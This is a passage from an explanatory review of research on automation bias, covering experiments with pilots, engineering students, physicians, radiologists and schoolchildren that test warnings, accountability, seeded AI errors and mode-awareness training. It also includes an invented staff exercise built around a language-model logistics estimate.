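Skitka does not report how the instruction affected responses to correct prompts, so readers cannot calculate each group's joint accuracy. This omission matters because the gain was small. If there were 88 correct prompts and six wrong ones, as in her earlier experiment, avoiding 1.25 commission errors would not make up for mishandling two more correct prompts. A student who checks the gauge should not reject a correct prompt, but might respond too late.

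Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in a journal in 2000 and reached the same conclusion about commission and omission errors. NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with two-person crews of professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them. The students' inexperience is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their errors.

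### A reminder from a language model

A newer experiment had more success with a reminder. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes how 400 people were randomly assigned to see advice from the language model GPT-4o in one of four forms. One form ended with a fixed line that began "Remember to verify this information". Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with the advice. The experimenters made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong.

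On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed less of the wrong advice and more of the right advice than people who saw the plain version. The reminder had no such effect with the jars. One possible reason is that people who doubt an argument can reread the question and look for the flaw, but people looking at the jars couldn't see many of the beans. The NASA students could check everything, but they had to use a joystick to stay on target at the same time.

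Even on the logic questions, the reminder did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Bo and colleagues also doubt that a constant reminder would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. Their participants saw it four times at most. They also tested highlighting the words the model was least sure of and withholding its final answer. Both changes tended to make people rely on the model less, whether it was right or wrong.

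### Making people accountable

Instructors often add that the user will be held accountable for the result. This might help, since the NASA students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the idea on airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation could lead them into both omission and commission errors. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference.

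In a later analysis of the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same correlation among students. The correlation could exist even if feeling accountable had no effect on anybody, so it doesn't show that a course should make people feel accountable.

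Suppose that temperament alone determines how often 100 pilots check alerts. Half are careful and check 80 percent of alerts, and the other half check 40 percent. Forty of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only ten of the others do. The 50 pilots who feel accountable then check 72 percent of alerts on average, and the remaining 50 check 48 percent. If an instructor persuaded all 100 to feel accountable, they would still check 60 percent on average, the same as before. It is also possible that the pilots actually studied concluded that they must have felt responsible because they had checked a lot. When describing their decisions, they were prone to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there.

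The random assignment avoids these problems because careful and careless pilots were equally likely to be in each group. Comparing those groups gives better evidence of what an instructor could achieve, and it showed no benefit.

Students may respond to accountability differently from professional pilots. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat-identification task in which 52 undergraduates had an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation also cites work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. Perhaps professional pilots, unlike undergraduates working for course credit, already feel about as accountable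 as an experimenter can make them. If so, telling staff officers that they are responsible for the plan may add little, because most of them already know it.

### Courses on language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the most demanding recent trial, which involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o available. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

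Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the seeded errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians with error-free advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those whose advice contained errors.

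These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the advice was wrong in only three of the second group's six cases. If that group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it scored about 28 points lower than the first on the other three. That gap could be smaller if physicians who spotted an error became suspicious and did worse on the sound cases too. Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

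The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable. It can't show that their training failed, because both groups had been through it. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* lists at least ten hours of instruction on language models as a condition of entry. To measure what the course achieved, the researchers would have needed untrained doctors as well, again with and without seeded errors. The benefit of training would then be

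*(untrained doctors' loss from seeded errors) − (trained doctors' loss from seeded errors)*

and only the second of these is known, at 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, the course spared its graduates 11. If they would have lost 14, it did nothing, and if they would have lost eight, it made matters worse, perhaps by giving doctors too much confidence in the model or in themselves.

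The same limitation applies to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, all trained in AI. Some researchers now supplement instruction with cues at the moment of decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

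*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical school exercise that had more participants but no untrained group. After a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, then consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94, with the weakest students gaining the most.

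Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had affected them, but apparently not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias, and suggest combining lectures with practice cases and faculty-led discussion. It is unknown whether the lecture helped. Without it, more than 26 students might have got worse, or fewer might have benefited from good advice.

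A comparison with untrained people is available only for schoolchildren. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils, most aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practiced judging prompts and answers. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the model needed.

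Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for untrained pupils. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often (74.4 percent for trained pupils and 79.2 percent for untrained pupils, a difference that could easily be chance). When trained pupils accepted a deficient prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, about twice as often as untrained pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

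This is roughly what a trainer would want, with more suspicion of bad material and little loss of good material. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on the deficient prompts they noticed more than it helped them notice such prompts. The pilots with the false fire message also failed to act on what they noticed. Practice may have helped the pupils do this, so the result may not be due only to what they were told. The school also assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The pupils did not have to check facts against an outside source, which is most of what a staff officer would have to do.

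By contrast, a short AI-literacy course in another school study did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations, according to the title of a 2025 preprint by Puppart and Aru that Clerc and colleagues cite.

### Whether training can prevent the bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results do not contradict that claim if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students who had just heard about commission errors still made them, and seeded errors still misled physicians who had 20 hours of training.

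The claim is too strong if it means that instruction is useless. The NASA experiment had a proper comparison group and found fewer commission errors among students who knew about the bias. The French workshop also had an untrained group, and the pupils who attended behaved differently two days later. The results from physicians and medical students are inconclusive.

The case for instruction is still modest, because it rests on one experiment with undergraduates and one with schoolchildren, neither of which followed people for more than two days. A headquarters that gives the lecture once a year would be assuming that the effect lasts a year, which neither experiment tested. The lecture takes so little time that it is probably worth giving anyway, provided that nobody counts it as a safeguard against omission errors.

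### A warning and a draft plan

Staff officers would have to apply the warning to several pages of prose. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of over-reliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a correct answer. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), most methods of reducing over-reliance come from the same kind of study, and researchers have less often studied people who use a model to write for work and don't want interruptions.

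A student in the NASA simulation could check a directive at a glance. If each statement in a staff draft takes five minutes to check, verifying all 40 statements in a draft would take more than three hours, and a staff comparing three such drafts would need a full working day. Officers under time pressure won't do this, even if ordered to. They will check whatever strikes them as odd, so they may miss a mistake that is well written.

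A more useful warning would name the statements to check and the source to check them against. An officer who has learned to compare bridge capacities with the engineers' report may well look up the one bridge that the whole plan depends on. The NASA result gives some hope of preventing this kind of commission error, in which the officer would otherwise act on a wrong capacity.

Omissions are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out an air-defense unit, it has no sentence about the unit for the officer to question, and he would have to go back to the intelligence reports to discover the gap. Explaining automation bias to students did not noticeably help them find unannounced events on four gauges and a map, even though all of these were in view. It is unlikely to do more for an officer who has many reports to check in another window.

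A headquarters could test its own lecture with a small experiment. Half of the next class would hear the lecture before a planning exercise and the other half afterward, so that nobody misses it. Both halves would review the same drafts, each seeded with some errors, and the instructors would count the wrong statements that officers accepted and the right ones that they struck out. About 30 officers in each half would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one the NASA explanation had compared with normal instruction.

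## Letting trainees experience automation failures

Besides telling trainees that an automated aid can be wrong, instructors can make it fail during training so that trainees see what happens when they don't check it. The failure should lower their trust in the aid and make them check it more often. It also shows them what a failure looks like, which a general warning does not.

Officers learn only slowly from ordinary use that an aid can fail. If an aid is wrong once in 100 uses, an officer who has used it 50 times has a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never having received a wrong answer. If he notices only half of its wrong answers, the chance that he has never noticed one rises to 78 percent.

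A trainee whose automated aid keeps giving correct answers may be learning not to check it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe a feedback loop in which each correct answer raises the user's trust and reduces his checking. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and they expected one failure to change trust more than one success does.

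Exposure to failures usually comes with a warning that failures happen, so an experiment has to separate their effects. Researchers in Berlin did this by warning everyone but letting only some people experience a failure.

### The Berlin simulation

The Berlin participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers used the clicks to track what each person checked. Participants also had to write down a reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. If they ordered the wrong repair,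 the alarm stayed on, so they soon found out that the diagnosis was wrong.

A warning alone did little to prevent automation bias in this simulation. In one experiment, Manzey and colleagues told 42 engineering students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was then right 18 times in a row before giving a wrong diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Fourteen other students diagnosed the same fault without an aid, and 13 got it right.

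Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had already tested exposure to failures with 24 people. During training, the aid gave some of them a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. In the test, five of the 24 participants (21 percent) followed a wrong diagnosis. The study is good evidence that exposure increases checking, but five errors are too few to show whether exposure also prevents errors. With 12 people in each group, the difference in errors would have been statistically significant only if all five had come from the group without exposure.

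### Faults that the aid did not report

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same simulation to study misses, in which the aid raises no alarm when something breaks. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Of the ten faults that occurred during training, the aid reported all ten to half of the students and only eight to the other half. To make sure the students exposed to misses knew about them, the experimenters had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute session how well they had done.

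The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Failure in the test | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had also experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| First miss | 80% overlooked the fault | 18.2% overlooked the fault |
| Second miss | 22.2% overlooked the fault | 18.2% overlooked the fault |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

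Experiencing misses in training greatly reduced students' omission errors at the first miss afterwards. These students also kept a closer watch while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others. By contrast, explaining automation bias in the NASA experiment did not significantly reduce omission errors.

The students who had only heard the warning nearly caught up at the second miss, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. An early failure in real use may therefore work as well as one in training, but training is safer because nobody depends on the spacecraft.

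The percentages for the students who had only heard the warning fit eight out of ten at the first miss and two out of nine at the second, although the group had 12 students. Some results are apparently missing, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. This probably doesn't matter much, because even if the two students missing from the first comparison had both noticed the fault, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

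The wrong diagnosis came last, after every student had experienced at least two misses, yet most students followed it. Those who caught the error had checked an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier diagnoses, compared with 49 percent for those who did not. Students therefore needed the habit of checking diagnoses, and experiencing misses had not made them check more.

### A second wrong diagnosis

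Manzey and colleagues later tested whether people who have received one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow another. They studied 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. The students learned to diagnose faults without the aid and had to pass a 45-minute test before continuing. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two papers provide a single result.

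Half of the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. All of them went on to receive either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, and then a final wrong one. These are the numbers who followed it:

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
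| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Experiencing a single earlier automation failure seems to have reduced commission errors from about 20 percent to 5 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more student with that experience had made the error.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. In the two-hour sessions, the totals were three and two, which is little evidence of lasting protection. Manzey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effect on behavior lasted, because students in the two-hour sessions who had received an early wrong diagnosis continued to check more. They opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and the gap did not close as the session went on. Their trust recovered, though it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure.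 The habit of checking may well last longer than the distrust that started it, but it is less clear whether the habit still prevents errors after two hours.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to check it, but four of those five could not say correctly what the readings had shown. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An instructor might counter it by having trainees write down each reading before they compare it with the diagnosis, though the experiment did not test this.

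Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that says training cannot prevent automation bias. His later experiment suggests that training can at least make commission errors less common, and he and his colleagues recommend that course designers consider exposing trainees to automation failures.

### Protection against one type of failure

For course designers, the most important result is that people who have experienced one type of failure tend to guard only against that type. In the Bahner experiment, students who had experienced misses watched the system more closely when the aid reported nothing, but did not check its diagnoses any more carefully. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the reverse pattern in a 2006 conference paper. People who had received wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more when the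 aid reported nothing. The 2006 finding is weaker evidence on its own because it came from an exploratory analysis, but it is consistent with the Bahner result.

Sauer and colleagues later found a similar limit after a longer interval. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. The aid was fully reliable for some trainees, missed faults for others, and gave wrong diagnoses to the rest. A week later, everyone worked with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained with misses showed a great deal of automation bias when they received a wrong diagnosis. The three kinds of training had also led to different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

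In the experiment with 88 students, the early and final failures were both wrong diagnoses by the aid. The experiment shows that exposure can help when the same type of failure recurs, but it did not test what happens when the aid misses a fault instead.

Bahner and colleagues regard such specific distrust as desirable in principle. If an aid is unreliable at raising alarms but always diagnoses correctly, its operator should watch for missed alarms and need not check the diagnoses. Their students trained with an aid like this, so they reasonably concluded that they could trust its diagnoses, but this was wrong in the test. An instructor who leaves out a type of failure may teach people that it doesn't happen.

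However, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to others. This might be more likely with a language model, which gives every answer in the same window and the same confident prose. An officer who notices an invented figure in its output may start to doubt everything it writes, or he may decide that it is unreliable with numbers and keep trusting its account of the terrain. The Berlin experiments can't show which would happen, because their aid had two clearly separate functions.

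It is also hard to say in general which type of failure deserves the most practice. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. They also detected fewer failures when they had more to do. Sauer and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong diagnoses caused far more errors than misses. The results don't necessarily conflict. A look at the instruments can be enough to dismiss a false alarm, because often no symptoms support it. A wrong diagnosis accompanies a real fault, so some of the symptoms may fit. A course for staff officers should therefore include plausible wrong statements as well as omissions.

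### Predictable and unpredictable emergencies

Airline pilots have long practiced failures in simulators, but a pilot who knows which failure is coming gets little practice in recognizing it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a test by Casner, Geven and Williams in which 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies resembled the ones they had practiced, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

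The test by Casner and his colleagues shows that skill in a routine drill may not carry over to a surprise. They did not compare two ways of training, so the test is not evidence that a different course would have done better.

Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 airline pilots practice engine and rudder failures in a simulator set up as a light twin-propeller aircraft, which most of them hardly knew. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated the same failure several times before moving to another. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and their failures varied in order, timing and direction. The second group took longer to identify the failures.

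All 20 pilots then flew from another airport. One engine gradually lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. They had to land, which they had not practiced with either failure. The pilots whose training had been unpredictable understood and handled the problem better. PsyPost quotes Landman as saying that simulator practice can help pilots switch quickly to a new understanding in a surprising situation.

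The experiment also included a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that read increasingly below the true speed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled it. Unpredictable practice thus helped pilots with a new version of failures they had practiced, but showed no sign of helping with a different kind of failure. This resembles the Berlin result, although with ten pilots in each group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also took place in a single session, so it does not show how long the advantage lasts.

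Neither experiment measured whether pilots relied too much on a decision aid, but they suggest that instructors should vary the form and position of seeded errors and not tell trainees in advance which drafts contain them. If every seeded error is a suspicious number in the third paragraph, trainees will only get better at finding that kind of error in that place.

### Seeded errors in medicine

A radiology teacher can introduce errors more easily than a flight instructor can make an engine fail, because the teacher only has to change the software's recommendation on a scan with a known diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Pesapane and colleagues did this. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, then with its recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the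 software. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one category on the scale for reporting suspicion of cancer.

When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases, or 36.1 percent. The least experienced did so in 41.7 percent of cases and the most experienced in 30.0 percent, though there were only two radiologists at each level. With heatmaps, the overall rate fell to 17.8 percent.

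Pesapane and colleagues and the researchers who tested AI-trained physicians in Pakistan used seeded errors to test doctors, not to teach them. Pesapane and colleagues do recommend teaching radiologists about common AI failures and using cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. This is sensible, but their experiment did not measure how doctors behave after such a course.

The radiology study may still contain a little accidental evidence about exposure to automation failures. If all six radiologists read the scans in the same order, they had already received 60 altered recommendations before they first saw the heatmaps. Some of the improvement could then have come from experience with the AI rather than from the heatmaps. Experience is probably not the main explanation, because nobody had told the radiologists which recommendations were wrong, and they can't have learned much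 from errors they never discovered.

A teaching hospital could measure the benefit without much extra work. Half of the trainees would discuss cases in which the AI had been wrong, and the other half would discuss the same scans with correct AI recommendations. A month later, both groups would read new scans, some with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. The teachers would count how many wrong recommendations each group followed and how many correct ones it rejected. The course should also include disagreements in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, because studying only the AI's mistakes would teach doctors to overrule it.

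### A staff exercise with a logistics estimate

An instructor might use the same approach with staff officers, as in this invented example. A brigade has to move 200 trucks 150 kilometers during eight hours of darkness, drawing its fuel from a depot near the start. Each officer receives a folder of source documents and a logistics estimate drafted by a language model. The draft contains 30 factual statements and the conclusion that the move can go ahead. The instructor has falsified two of the statements and removed a constraint that the draft should include.

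| Seeded error | In the draft | In the folder | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | The move will take 9,000 liters of fuel. | A planning table gives 60 liters per truck for this distance, which makes 12,000 liters. | Compare the figure with the table. |
| Omitted constraint | No limit on the bridge appears. | An engineers' notice allows 20 trucks an hour across the bridge. | List the constraints in the folder, then look for each one in the draft. |
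| Outdated source | The depot holds 15,000 liters, according to Monday's stock report. | Wednesday's report gives 8,000 liters. | Look for a later report. |

The move can't go ahead as planned. The depot is 4,000 liters short, and the trucks need ten hours to cross the bridge.

Each error requires a different check. An officer who only looks up the draft's citations will confirm the outdated stock figure, because Monday's report gives 15,000 liters, and even one who verifies all 30 statements may overlook the bridge. Since exposure to one type of failure may not protect against another, trainees should experience all three.

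The officers have 90 minutes, enough for 18 checks if each takes five minutes, so they have to decide which statements matter most. For each statement they check, they write down what they found in the source document. This helps the instructor distinguish officers who never opened Wednesday's report from those who opened it but did not take in the figure.

Afterward, the instructor goes through the errors and their consequences, such as the 40 trucks still waiting in the open at dawn after 160 have crossed the bridge. In the Berlin simulation, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, but a planning exercise has no such signal. Officers who don't learn what they missed may leave more confident in the model than before.

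The officers then review two more drafts about other operations. One contains the same types of error in a different form, perhaps an invented ammunition requirement, a missing weight limit and an old list of available trucks. The other contains no seeded errors. The officers know only that a draft may contain seeded errors. The instructor can prepare all the drafts in advance, so that a model update doesn't change the exercise, but should base the errors on mistakes that users have recorded.

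### Scoring the exercise

The instructor should record at least these results for each officer:

- wrong statements accepted, with invented figures and outdated sources counted separately
- omitted constraints that the officer did not add
- correct statements that the officer struck out or changed for the worse
- errors that the officer noticed but replaced with another wrong answer
- sources checked and time taken
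- whether the officer's final recommendation was sound

Striking out a correct statement is a mistake, but checking it and keeping it is not, though it takes time. Suppose one officer finds all three errors in the first draft but also strikes out seven of its 28 correct statements, while another finds two of the errors and strikes out one correct statement. The first officer scores higher if the instructor counts only seeded errors, but handled only 24 of the 31 items correctly, compared with the second officer's 29. The commander might still prefer the first officer if the error the second missed was the one about the bridge, so the instructor should report separately how many errors each officer found and how many correct statements each struck out.

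Experiencing failures could make trainees distrust automation too much. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and then give its errors too much weight. Bahner and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues do not report whether students exposed to failures rejected more correct diagnoses, so their experiments do not rule out this risk.

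One precaution is to tell officers after the exercise that the instructor planted the errors, and to tell them how often the model makes such errors in real work, if the headquarters has measured this. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which people searched for underwater mines with an automated aid. Those who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not. Telling officers the measured rate may therefore reduce some of the distrust that an exercise full of errors creates.

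To find out whether the exercise works, the headquarters should give half of the class the same warning and the same number of drafts, but with no seeded errors. A month later, both halves should review new drafts containing the three practiced types of error and one that nobody has practiced, such as a correct figure attached to the wrong unit. If the officers who practiced with errors do better than the others on the three familiar types but not on the new one, their protection is as specific as the Berlin students' was.

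The headquarters should also repeat the exercise when the model changes substantially. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which the aid's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in its reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance. Officers may likewise keep trusting a new version of a language model as much as the old one, even if its reliability has changed.

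## Teaching how the system works and what it is doing

Practice with seeded errors seems to protect people mainly against the types of error they have practiced. Someone who understands how an aid works might also anticipate failures they have never met. Researchers call this understanding a mental model, which covers what a system does, on what inputs, and how it fails. Mode awareness is knowing which of its defined operating states a system is currently in and what it will do next.

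Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe a crew with a gap in their mental model. In 2007, soon after an American Airlines jet took off from St. Louis, a light showed that a starter valve on one engine was stuck open. The pilots weren't sure what the light meant and did not open the checklist for it. Moments later the fire alarm went off, which seemed to surprise the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to cause a fire. The light worked properly, but it was of little use to the pilots because they did not know what the fault could lead to.

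### How cockpit modes work

An airliner's autopilot steers the aircraft, and its autothrottle moves the levers that control engine thrust. Both can work in several ways, called modes, and modern systems typically have more than 20. To descend from 10,000 feet to 6,100, a pilot sets 6,100 on a control panel and presses a button to choose a mode. In flight level change mode, the automation reduces thrust and lowers the nose to hold a set speed until the aircraft reaches the new altitude. In another mode, it follows a path stored in the flight computer, including any minimum heights along the way.

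A strip at the top of the pilot's main display shows short labels for the modes controlling thrust, direction and height. As the aircraft nears 6,100 feet, the automation switches to a mode that levels it off, then to one that holds the altitude. The pilot presses nothing, and the only sign of the switch may be a new label. The control panel shows what the pilot asked for, while the strip shows what the automation is doing. A pilot who looks only at the panel can easily assume that the automation is doing what was asked.

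The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reproduces a Boeing 757 captain's report of such a descent. Air traffic control had cleared the aircraft for an approach that required it to stay at or above 10,000 feet until it passed a certain point. The first officer set 6,100 feet and selected flight level change, which took no account of the restriction. While the captain was checking the flight computer and working out their position, the aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet just before the point. The automation had done what the first officer selected, so a fault alarm would not have helped.

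### The Asiana crash at San Francisco

Mode confusion had far worse results on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing at San Francisco in July 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The weather was clear, and the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The captain at the controls was experienced but had flown the 777 for fewer than 50 hours, and an instructor sat beside him. This is how they lost automatic control of their speed:

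1. The aircraft was too high. At about 1,600 feet, the captain selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster.
2. The altitude window was set to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. The automation therefore began to climb.
3. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Because he had overridden the levers in that mode, the autothrottle changed to a mode labeled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.
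5. The captain thought that the autothrottle was still maintaining the speed. It fell to about 103 knots, more than 30 below the target.

The crew tried to climb away too late, and the tail hit a seawall in front of the runway. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) cites the accident as evidence that over-reliance persists even in mature safety systems, but gives the death toll as four instead of three.

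The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and not monitoring their speed, among other things. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described the autothrottle inadequately. In most circumstances, a 777's autothrottle restores speed when the plane gets too slow, even if the pilots have left it armed but inactive, but it does not do so in HOLD. The captain's mental model would therefore have worked on nearly every flight, so ordinary experience was unlikely to correct it. Instructors have to teach such an exception deliberately, preferably by letting trainees encounter it in a simulator.

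### Whether pilots look at the mode display

Knowing what HOLD means helps only a pilot who notices the label. In one experiment, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events while researchers tracked their eyes. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice that the automation had changed modes. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers also found gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation. In another eye-tracking experiment, published in 2006, crews used various methods to keep track of the autopilot and relied little on the labels.

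Using the autopilot also changes what pilots look at. *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) compared Boeing 737 crews flying with and without it. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time looking at the main flight instrument fell from 212.8 seconds to 47.8, while time on the navigation display rose from 18 seconds to 52.5. The monitoring pilot's gaze shifted in the same direction. Some shift is sensible, since a pilot who isn't steering has less need to watch the aircraft's attitude, but it makes both pilots less likely to see an early sign that the automation is doing something they don't expect.

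A University of Michigan report for the FAA found limited data and guidance on how pilots should monitor the flight deck. An instructor with an eye tracker could therefore show a trainee that he never looked at the mode labels, but would have less evidence on how often he should look at them.

### Training, callouts and stepping down

A NASA experiment suggests that teaching pilots the logic of the automation's modes helps. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Feary, McCrobie and colleagues had three groups of airline pilots fly a complete flight in a simulator. One group had no preparation, and another first took a course on how the automation controls climbs and descents. The third group took the same course and also had a new display, which described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. Pilots who took the course performed better than those who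 did not, and pilots who had both did best. No group had only the display, so we can't tell whether the display would have helped without the course. The experiment also tested pilots on the system they had just studied, where a course is most likely to help.

Many airlines also require pilots to read mode changes aloud. The pilot who selects a mode waits for the label to appear and calls it out, and the other pilot confirms it. This makes both look at the strip instead of the button, and gives them a chance to notice if the automation has done something unexpected. Callouts probably work less well for changes the automation makes on its own, because no button press reminds the pilots to look. The "Verify" prompt in the NASA student experiment had the same limitation.

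The FAA's current advisory guidance on flightpath management, from 2022, covers hand flying, automated systems and monitoring together, because the crew has to control the aircraft's path whichever they are using. An instructor who follows this approach starts with what the aircraft should be doing, then asks whether the active mode will do it. The 757 crew knew they had to stay above 10,000 feet, so this question might have exposed the problem before they began to descend.

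Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or disconnect it entirely, until they understand the situation again. Ong and colleagues, who include three of Lufthansa's flight-safety staff, describe this as part of one of the profession's "golden rules". In the 757, for instance, the first officer could have switched to a mode that just holds the current altitude, and flown by hand if that did not work.

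Reducing automation also requires some understanding of it. The Asiana captain disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle in a mode that did not control speed. In 2013, a working group of regulators and industry reported to the FAA that several airlines had tried to define fixed levels of automation and found them impractical. Pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer on and off in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order from least to most automated. A crew that reduces automation therefore has to check what is still on and what each remaining part is controlling.

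A Qantas crew did something similar with automated advice in 2010, after an engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart and damaged much of the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts, some of which prompted them to repeat earlier actions, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Eventually they put the list of faults aside, worked out which systems they still had, and planned a landing around those. Everyone survived. The pilots could do this because they knew what an A380 needs to land.

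### When the aircraft differs from what pilots were taught

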